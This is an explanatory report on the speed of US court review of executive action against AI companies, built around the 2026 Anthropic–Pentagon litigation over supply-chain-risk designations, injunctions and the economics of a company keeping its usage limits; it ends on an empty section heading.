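# Whether courts act fast enough to check executive action against AI companies

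## How a company gets a court order against the government

US federal courts can order the government to stop treating a company unlawfully, but they take weeks or months, while the executive branch can act in hours. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for "all lawful uses", with no exception for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, the government stopped doing business with it, and Anthropic sued on March 9. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), a running summary of the litigation, listed the case as still open in November.

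The two exceptions were safety commitments, which are limits that a company places on how it builds or releases its AI, or on how customers use it, whether in a contract, a usage policy or a public promise. Companies can train some limits into the model itself, but Anthropic's limits on military use were only written terms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. If a company signs away a limit of that kind under pressure, a later ruling against the government will not by itself restore it to the contract. So the question is whether a court can step in before the company gives way.

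### What the government can do to a company

The simplest step the government can take against an AI company is to stop buying from it. The government may choose its suppliers much as a private customer does, and a standard clause in federal contracts lets it end a contract for its own convenience. Companies have few grounds to object. Even Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in California, wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick another AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch.

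Debarment goes further, because it shuts a company out of contracts across the executive branch, usually for a set number of years. Other contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. Federal regulations entitle the company to notice and a chance to respond. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. It lets the government exclude the supplier from certain contracts and from other contractors' government work, so the supplier can lose private customers too.

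Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends a technology abroad, and then refuse the license. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does the opposite of excluding a company. It lets the president require companies to accept orders that serve national defense and to fill them first. Hegseth raised it in the same February meeting as a way to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

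Officials can also threaten a company. A threat takes no paperwork, and unless an order follows, the company has much less to put before a judge. It may still have a claim, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

### The two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes at once, and the differences between them determined which court heard which claims. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, grew out of a concern in Congress in 2010 that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. Congress passed the newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713), *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, in 2018 for the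 whole executive branch.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Where the risk comes from | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
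| What it covers | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Information technology of nearly every kind, including cloud services and products with software inside |
| Warning to the supplier | No requirement in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
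| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The same, though an urgent case can delay it |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| Expiry | None | December 31, 2033 |

Under the urgent procedure in section 4713, an agency head can exclude a supplier before hearing from it if he finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. He must then give notice "as soon as practicable", consider the supplier's answer promptly and change the decision if the answer warrants it.

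Section 3252 lets an agency head withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security. The statute then rules out review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a complaint about how the government awarded a contract, and the wording leaves some doubt whether the bar covers every kind of lawsuit or only protests. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon disclosed its reasons by filing its whole record on the public docket.

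Congress also loosened section 3252 in December 2024. Until then, the Secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The statute now requires him only to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". But the Pentagon's regulations still contained the older requirement in 2026, and Judge Lin held the department to it.

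The two designations affect contractors differently. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the government conceded that, under the section 3252 designation, a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. Section 4713 might cover the same use. The standard clause implementing section 4713 requires contractors to check their work for the excluded supplier's products, report any they find within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with them within ten.

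Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the broader wording of section 4713. The technology trade association CCIA criticizes that result in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the term "supply chain risk".

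### Getting into court

Most challenges to federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under the APA, a court can usually review only a final action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Congress has exempted some decisions from APA review, including export licensing under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies challenging those licensing decisions are left mainly with constitutional claims.

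Whether an agency's action counts as final can gain either side weeks. On February 27 Hegseth announced on the social network X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that the post had "absolutely no legal effect at all", as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend noted in *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. Judge Lin still treated it as a final action, because the head of the department had issued it in unqualified terms and companies could hardly regard compliance as optional. She found no final action by five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had suspended or restricted Claude, but the evidence did not show that they had finished deciding, so Anthropic's APA claim against them failed, though its constitutional claims against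 them succeeded.

Then the company has to pick the right court. District courts hear most suits against agencies, but Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to hear challenges under section 4713. Anthropic therefore filed twice on March 9. In California it filed a complaint, which sets out the facts, the legal claims and the order the plaintiff wants. In Washington it filed a petition for review, a much shorter document in which Anthropic (2026) identified the determination it was contesting and the statute that allowed the challenge. Direct review can bring a final answer sooner because it skips the district court, but it also means that no trial judge is available to take evidence and issue a quick injunction.

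### What the company has to prove

"Arbitrary and capricious" is the APA's test for bad reasoning. An agency fails it by relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges do not ask whether they would have decided differently, and many weak decisions survive the test. A company can argue separately that the agency exceeded its statute or skipped a required step.

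To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a buyer, and weigh its practical needs against the speaker's interest in speaking.

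Due process under the Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something the law protects. A company has no right to win a contract, but it has a right to be considered for one, and courts protect that right when the government damages the company's reputation while barring it from federal work. When the matter is truly urgent, the government can sometimes act first and hear the company afterward.

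All three grounds protect a safety commitment only indirectly. They stop the government from punishing a company for what it said, or from acting without reasons or a hearing, but they don't require an agency to buy a product on the seller's terms. The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential.

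The government also makes a wider argument about who should carry the risk. It argues that military officials answer for operations and know things that judges do not, and that a supplier whose product might refuse a task in wartime is a practical problem whatever the supplier's motives. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted much of this and, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary, treated weighing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Lin agreed that courts owe deference on national security, but she found no articulable basis for the fear of sabotage.

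### Relief before the final decision

A full ruling takes months, so a company under pressure first asks for interim relief, which is any order that suspends the government's action until the court makes its final decision. The quickest kind is a temporary restraining order. *Supreme Court Emergency Orders* compares it to an emergency brake that a judge can pull without a hearing, based on the first papers filed. In federal court, an order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) describes dozens of suits in which plaintiffs sought this kind of emergency relief against Trump administration actions.

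A preliminary injunction comes next and blocks the action until final judgment. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which according to *A Mild Winter* (2013) was the first case in which the Supreme Court endorsed a four-part standard for these injunctions. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning the legal claims themselves;
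2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the parties favors it; and
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, a national security case, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because sonar can injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that requiring only a possibility of irreparable harm was too lenient, and that in any case the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests. It did not have to decide whether the Navy had broken the law. An AI company with the better legal argument may likewise lose at this stage if the judges believe that the military needs to act now.

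The equivalent in an appeals court is a stay, which suspends a government decision or a lower court's ruling during review. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man wanted to halt his deportation while a court reviewed it. The Supreme Court observed that a decision may come too late for the party that sought it. Its test considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. *Supreme Court Holds Traditional Stay Standard Applies* notes that the first two count most.

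When the opposing party is the government, courts treat its interest and the public's as a single factor. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule to Anthropic in an order of April 8, 2026, which called a stay an "extraordinary remedy" and refused to grant one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced the order.

If the government loses in a district court, it too can ask the appeals court for a stay, which would suspend the injunction. Judges sometimes delay their own orders to give it time to ask, and Judge Lin delayed her injunction by seven days for that reason.

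### From interim relief to a final judgment

The court then turns to the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision. Courts normally judge an APA claim on that record alone and disregard reasons the agency thought of later. They look beyond the record for constitutional claims and when there are signs of bad faith. A company may first see the case against it in this record. Anthropic did not receive the documents behind its section 3252 designation until after it had sued.

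After the record is filed, both sides usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. A judge who finds an agency decision unlawful will ordinarily cancel it (vacatur). The judge can instead order the agency to correct the decision but leave it in force in the meantime (remand without vacatur), and a company that wins only on procedure may get this remedy. In August 2026, for example, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied the lidar maker Hesai a hearing before listing it as a Chinese military company, but left the listing in place.

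The losing side can appeal to a three-judge panel, and then ask all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). Courts seldom agree to do this. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, after losing before the panel. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The last appeal is to the Supreme Court, which takes a case only if at least four of its nine justices vote to, although it can rule on emergency requests at any earlier point.

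### Three intervals, and the money lost in between

How much going to court helps a company depends on three lengths of time, all counted in days from the government's action. The first is how long it takes for the company to lose contracts, customers or investors that it cannot easily win back. The second, the time to first relief, is how long it takes for a court to issue the first order suspending the action. The third, the time to final ruling, is how long it takes to reach a judgment that no court can still change.

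The measures of February 27 began causing damage the same day, as agencies blocked access to Claude. A court granted the first relief, an injunction, after 27 days, but it did not take effect until day 34. The courts never granted interim relief from the section 4713 exclusion, and neither case had a final ruling by November.

A company that wins its case will seldom recover what it lost while the case was pending. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has agreed. In the APA, Congress agreed only to suits for relief "other than money damages", so a successful plaintiff gets the unlawful decision canceled but no payment for the months it was in force. The Tucker Act allows claims for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, but if the government ended the contract for convenience, the company normally recovers only its costs and a profit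 on work already done, not the profit it expected from the rest. A contract claim also doesn't cover business lost because private customers left out of fear. Nor can the company get damages for First Amendment retaliation by suing federal officials personally, because the Supreme Court refused to allow such suits in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

Immunity does help the company show irreparable harm. *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017) explains that harm is irreparable when the plaintiff has no adequate alternative remedy, usually money damages. Many judges accept that a loss nobody will repay is irreparable, at least if it is large. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against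 the estimate, and Judge Lin relied on it when she found a permanent injunction justified.

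## What theories of executive power predict about slow courts

Scholars of presidential power debated slow courts long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They were writing about wars, financial crises and executive orders, but their theories imply different answers about whether a court can help a company before it gives in. Some legal scholars think that judges act too late to matter much, and that politics restrains presidents instead. Their critics reply that law has an effect before judges rule, because people plan around what a judge would do. Political scientists who study executive orders stress how much a president gains by acting first and leaving others to undo the result.

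### Judges in an emergency

*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) compares the US government's responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Its main idea comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period, who thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. Legislators and judges work with general rules based on past events, while agencies have to deal with current ones. By the time a case reaches a judge, the executive's program has either worked or failed, and only "mop-up work" remains.

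In both crises that Posner and Vermeule describe, a visible shock revealed a danger that most people knew little about, and the experts disagreed over what to do. A judge in that position knows that the agency has better information, so even a judge who isn't timid has good reason to let the executive go ahead. Posner and Vermeule regard this as a limit on what courts can do, and they think it pointless to ask what courts ought to do without first accepting it. The same reasoning is the core of the government's own case for deference.

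Judges become more willing to rule against the executive as alarm over an emergency fades. Between 2001 and 2004 they said very little about counterterrorism policy. In 2004 the Supreme Court let the government keep detaining people it considered enemy combatants, but required that they get some chance to contest their detention. The Court ruled against the military commissions at Guantanamo Bay in 2006 and gave the detainees there access to federal courts in 2008, by which time President George W. Bush had lost much of his credibility. Even then, the Court didn't order anyone's release. A company losing contracts every week can't wait years for judges to become willing to rule against the government.

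In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule extend the argument beyond emergencies. They think that statutes and courts do little to restrain a modern president, but that public opinion and elections do enough to make tyranny unlikely. An AI company that accepted this view would spend less on lawyers and more on winning over voters, customers and members of Congress.

How well the theory fits a company's case depends partly on whether there is an emergency. Anthropic's dispute began with a disagreement over contract terms, not a sudden event like the 2001 attacks. If judges defer mainly in emergencies, officials have a reason to describe an ordinary dispute as urgent. Deference also varies over time. In The Washington Post's *Trump has the worst record at the Supreme Court* (2020), Posner himself and the political scientist Lee Epstein discussed a long decline in how often presidents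 win there. They thought the most likely reason was that the public had lost confidence in the other institutions of government. The political checks may be weak too. Bradley and Morrison (2016), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, note growing doubt that these checks work reliably.

### Bargaining before any ruling

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of *The Executive Unbound*, objects to treating law and politics as separate restraints. The review opens with the 2008 financial crisis, when the House of Representatives voted down the administration's $700 billion rescue plan on September 29. Members had political reasons to vote no, but their votes mattered because the Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The administration got its money only after Congress had added more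 oversight.

Other critics concede that legal rules are often vague, but deny that vague rules permit everything. They argue that even if a president can break a law in secret, this doesn't show that the law has no effect, just as traffic law still has an effect even though drivers can run red lights.

Much of the courts' effect on executive action comes before anyone sues. Wise's *Presidential Directives* describes how the White House budget office circulates draft executive orders among the agencies, partly to find provisions that judges would strike down. About a third of orders skip this step. President Trump's first two orders restricting immigration, in 2017, did not go through the full process, and both lost in court. Agency staff helped prepare the third, which survived. It still kept out most of the travelers he wanted to exclude, so the law changed his methods more than his results.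 Similarly, an agency that loses to an AI company because it skipped a procedural step may be able to follow the procedure and exclude the company again.

Companies also anticipate what courts would do. The standard account of this comes from "Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law", a 1979 article about divorce by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser. Most divorcing couples settle without a trial, but what each spouse could expect from a judge influences what they will accept. Mnookin and Kornhauser added that the settlement depends on how uncertain the judge's decision is, how each side feels about risk, and how well each can withstand a long dispute. Similarly, an AI company with a strong legal claim should get better terms from the Pentagon, even if it never sues.

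A slow court weakens a company's legal claim as a bargaining tool. If the company is losing money and the government isn't, the company will accept worse terms to end the dispute sooner, even though the law and the evidence haven't changed. The government may also want a quick end, for example if its staff rely on the company's product and the replacement is worse. So the shadow-of-the-law argument doesn't by itself show which side will give way, because that depends on which side the delay hurts more.

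### The advantage of acting first

*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) argues that because the Constitution doesn't set exact limits on executive power, a president can act in the gray areas immediately and without warning, leaving Congress and the courts to respond after the fact. He wins by default if they don't respond, and even if they do, the response "could take years" and he may keep much of what he wanted.

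They illustrate the advantage with a model in which every policy is a point on a line, with most of Congress toward one end and the president toward the other. When only Congress can change policy, the president can do no more than veto. When he can act alone, he moves the policy toward his own end, as far as a third of the members will still defend. If Congress tries to move it back, he vetoes the attempt, and his opponents can't find the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

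Congress can check a president more effectively when he needs new money, because he has to persuade it to appropriate the funds. Cutting off a supplier requires no appropriation, so this power does little to help a company in Anthropic's position.

Moe and Howell argue that courts threaten the president more than Congress does, because nine justices can agree on a decision far more easily than hundreds of legislators can, and because the president can't bargain with the justices. Judges still have reasons to favor him, since presidents appoint them and they depend on the executive branch to carry out their rulings. Moe and Howell therefore expect courts to avoid many disputes about presidential power and to read statutes in the president's favor in the others. They expect judges to rule against a president mainly when he has misjudged the politics and done something very unpopular.

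*Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) tests the theory against the historical record. Presidents issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, roughly 130 a year. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt used dozens of orders to take over aviation plants, shipbuilders and thousands of coal companies. Howell considers these takings clear violations of the Fifth Amendment, but the courts overturned none of them.

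Howell also compared how presidents did at each level of the federal courts when someone challenged an executive order as unconstitutional or contrary to a statute. According to Thunberg's summary in *Judging the Margins* (2015), presidents were likely to win in the district and appeals courts, and only the Supreme Court constrained them. Howell's explanation was that a president has little reason to obey a lower court, while a Supreme Court ruling attracts so much attention that ignoring it would harm the president.

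These results don't transfer easily to AI companies. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* explains that before Trump took office, people seldom sued over a president's order itself and usually waited to challenge an agency's action under it. A study of direct challenges therefore leaves out most disputes like Anthropic's. Thunberg, who makes a similar criticism, found 560 appeals court decisions from 1943 to 2013 that involved an executive order. In some, the judges left the order standing but limited what an agency could do with it. In 1998, for example, the D.C. Circuit accepted that agencies could withhold documents under an order on classified information, but required them to explain why releasing the documents would endanger national security.

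A president's success rate in court is also hard to interpret, because either of two explanations could account for his wins. Judges may defer to him, as Moe and Howell expect, or his lawyers may have already removed whatever a judge would have struck down, as the shadow-of-the-law view implies.

The government's record in 2025 was very different. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) counted 274 challenges to executive orders, or to agency action based on them, that reached a clear outcome that year. Judges blocked the government at least in part in 232 of them, or about 85 percent. Judges appointed by Republican presidents ruled against the orders about 77 percent of the time, so party loyalty explains only a little of this. A lack of caution may explain more. Moe and Howell assumed that presidents would choose carefully when to act and avoid going too far, but States United's *Executive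 (Dis)Order* counted 292 executive orders between January 20, 2025, and October 22, 2026, more than either George W. Bush or Barack Obama issued in eight years.

The courts' roles also seem to have changed. Howell found that only the Supreme Court constrained presidents, but the political scientist Jasmine Farrier describes district judges delaying or halting many of the administration's actions in 2025, while the administration made a record number of emergency requests to the Supreme Court. She doubts that the Supreme Court alone will reverse the administration's agenda. A company is therefore more likely to win early in a district court, but less likely to keep that win.

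The political scientists Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner question how much presidents gain by acting alone. In the Niskanen Center's *Do Presidents Have the Power to Act Alone*, the interviewer summarizes their finding that major unilateral actions are rare because Congress and the courts can turn the public against a president. If so, even late rulings help deter presidents from acting alone.

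### When a company should hold out

None of these theories specifies how slow is too slow. A simple model can, for a company deciding whether to keep a safety commitment while it waits for a court. Suppose the company loses L each week while the government's order stands, and waits T weeks for a ruling on interim relief. It wins with probability p. If the court refuses relief, it loses a further R. It should hold out if

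L × T + (1 − p) × R < V

where V is what the commitment is worth to the company, in money. The first term is the loss from waiting and the second is the average loss from being refused.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that L is $20 million, p is 0.6, R is $500 million and V is $400 million.

| Wait for a ruling | Loss from waiting | Average loss from refusal | Total | What the company does |
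|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $80 million | $200 million | $280 million | Holds out |
| 10 weeks | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million | Could go either way |
| 26 weeks | $520 million | $200 million | $720 million | Gives way |

Anthropic waited about four weeks for its injunction in California. With these figures, a company expecting the same wait would hold out, but it would give way if it expected to wait more than ten weeks. A company facing the 26-week wait would give way even if it were certain to win, because it would lose $520 million before the ruling.

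The totals also show that delay weakens the company's bargaining position. The company should refuse any settlement that costs it more than $280 million if the wait is four weeks, but it should accept one that costs $700 million if the wait is 26 weeks, even though the strength of its legal case hasn't changed.

Faster interim rulings reduce T, and each week saved is worth $20 million here, but they don't reduce the other $200 million. A company that values its commitment at only $150 million would give way even if the court ruled at once. So would the company in the table if its chance of winning were below 20 percent, because its average loss from refusing, even without delay, would then exceed $400 million. A stronger legal claim raises p, but a rushed hearing could lower it if the company hasn't yet seen the government's evidence.

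Part of R may depend on a different kind of speed, that of the final judgment. If a company is refused interim relief and keeps losing $20 million a week, it loses $500 million in 25 weeks, and a quicker final judgment would reduce that loss. But if R consists of customers who have signed long contracts with a competitor, a quicker judgment may not bring them back.

The assumption that losses arrive evenly is doubtful, since customers may leave as soon as they hear of the order. Suppose the company loses $150 million in each of the first two weeks and nothing after that. Its total is $500 million whether it waits four weeks or 26, so it gives in either way. A ruling after one week would reduce the total to $350 million, and the company would hold out. A temporary restraining order could then save the commitment, but a preliminary injunction a month later would come too late.

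The model also uses an average, which suits a large company better than a small one. Even with a four-week wait, the company in the example has a 40 percent chance of losing $580 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it may settle even though holding out is better on average.

The model omits several other factors. A company that gives way may lose its reputation with customers who chose it for its limits, and researchers who joined because of those limits may resign, which makes holding out more attractive. Repeated dealings with the government could favor either choice, because giving way once invites further demands, but suing may make officials less helpful when the company next needs a license or a contract. The model also treats the government's order as given, whereas officials who expect a 26-week wait may issue an order they expect courts to reject, because the company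 will probably give way first.

We also can't infer from the model who ought to win, because V is the value of the commitment to the company, and the public may value it more or less. A pending case also burdens the military, which may have to do without a tool it wants or, if a court suspends an exclusion, tolerate a supplier it distrusts in its systems. A faster ruling helps whichever side is right, but faster interim relief can hurt the government if the judge turns out to be wrong.

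### Evidence that could contradict each view

All three views are consistent with companies giving in before a court rules, so counting those cases won't help us choose between them. The timing of rulings and the terms of settlements are more useful evidence.

If Posner and Vermeule are right, judges will refuse relief in the first weeks of a dispute when officials claim that national security is at stake, and become more willing to grant it as the urgency fades. When the government backs down, it will be because of public opinion, Congress or the market. Prompt injunctions in security cases would count against their theory, provided that the government obeyed the orders and did not soon get them suspended on appeal. So would evidence that companies win early relief as often in security cases as in ordinary ones.

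The theory of bargaining in the shadow of the law predicts that the strength of a legal claim affects results before any judge rules. Companies with better claims should hold out more often or settle on better terms, and officials should drop or rewrite orders when their lawyers warn them of legal weaknesses. The best test is a group of companies with nearly the same legal claim, such as the law firms that Trump targeted with similar executive orders in 2025. Some of those firms settled and others sued. If their choices depended on how much they relied on government business and not at all on their chances in court, the law would have had very little influence on the bargaining.

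Moe and Howell's theory implies that the government keeps much of what it gained even after it loses in court. A researcher could test this by looking at a company some months after it wins. If its customers had returned, its contracts still contained the disputed limits and its competitors had kept theirs, the government would have gained little by moving first.

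## Anthropic and the Pentagon, from ultimatum to appeal

President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic on February 27, 2026. Anthropic filed two suits ten days later, on March 9, and won an injunction 17 days after that. In November it was still waiting for a final decision. The table shows the number of days since the announcement and since the filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ban | Days since the suits |
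|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic his ultimatum | | |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses | | |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 | |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the designations | 4 | |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington | 10 | 0 |
| March 26 | Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 27 | 17 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | 40 | 30 |
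| May 19 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 81 | 71 |
| June 3 | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | 96 | 86 |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic | 181 | 171 |
| September 1 or 2 | The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude | 186 or 187 | 176 or 177 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government | 210 | 200 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 | 218 |

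### The contract talks

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. National security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike on its own.

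In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because he thought Claude was too unreliable for decisions where a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not limit much.

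On January 9 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. From then on, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a policy that covered every supplier. The argument was also becoming public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12.

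The Pentagon's distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

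### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and did not describe the models as insecure. But he said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and no vendor would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

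Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and called the decision "final."

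Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday, and Anthropic received the notices on Wednesday. That Wednesday morning, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Judge Lin dates this order March 5, while the D.C. Circuit dates it March 6.

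Anthropic had to sue before it had seen the government's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it received the section 4713 determination only on March 19, ten days after it filed suit. Even so, Anthropic spent ten of the 27 days between the ban and the first injunction preparing to sue. A smaller company without outside lawyers ready to work on two suits at once would probably have needed longer.

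### What Anthropic lost in the first month

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the afternoon of the ban. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on Saturday and the Treasury on Monday. A nuclear security agency in the Department of Energy also ordered contractors to pause work that used Claude. This account is based on the government's internal messages and public announcements.

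The evidence of lost private business comes mostly from Anthropic's executives, in written declarations to the court. They said one partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. They also reported worried inquiries from investors and from more than a hundred business customers. Several law firms had advised Pentagon contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Technology trade associations supported this account in their own brief, describing terminated contracts and frozen partnerships among their members.

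Anthropic forecast that it would lose several billion dollars in revenue if the full ban continued, and it had an obvious reason to make the threat look serious. For the period before the injunction, Judge Lin's order documents only one customer that had switched and many others that were considering it.

The government answered that Anthropic was hardly in danger, because its revenue was growing in the spring and its valuation had risen. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the ban. But her injunction did not affect the section 4713 exclusion, which applied throughout those months, so the growth does suggest that a company of Anthropic's size could absorb exclusion from military work. It does not show whether Anthropic would also have survived a ban on dealing with every Pentagon contractor, because Judge Lin blocked that ban after 27 days.

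### What the injunction required

Judge Lin's order of March 26 stopped federal agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. It returned both sides to where they had stood on February 27, before the two posts. It did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, stop it from lawfully moving to other AI suppliers, or add the two limits to any contract. An agency could still drop Claude for a better or cheaper product, but not to comply with Trump's directive.

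The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. When Judge Lin issued her final ruling in August, she refused to delay it for even seven days, because officials had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any damage. The government may have been patient because the injunction was harmless. It may also have been patient because the section 4713 exclusion, which was still in force, gave the Pentagon most of the protection it wanted for its own systems and left little reason to fight over the rest.

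The exclusion stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend it, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and defense contractors could do unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

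Officials soon wanted Anthropic's newest model despite the dispute. On April 7 the company announced that it would provide the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around that time. It is therefore hard to say how much of Anthropic's recovery was due to the injunction and how much to the government's demand for Mythos.

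### Six months to a ruling in Washington

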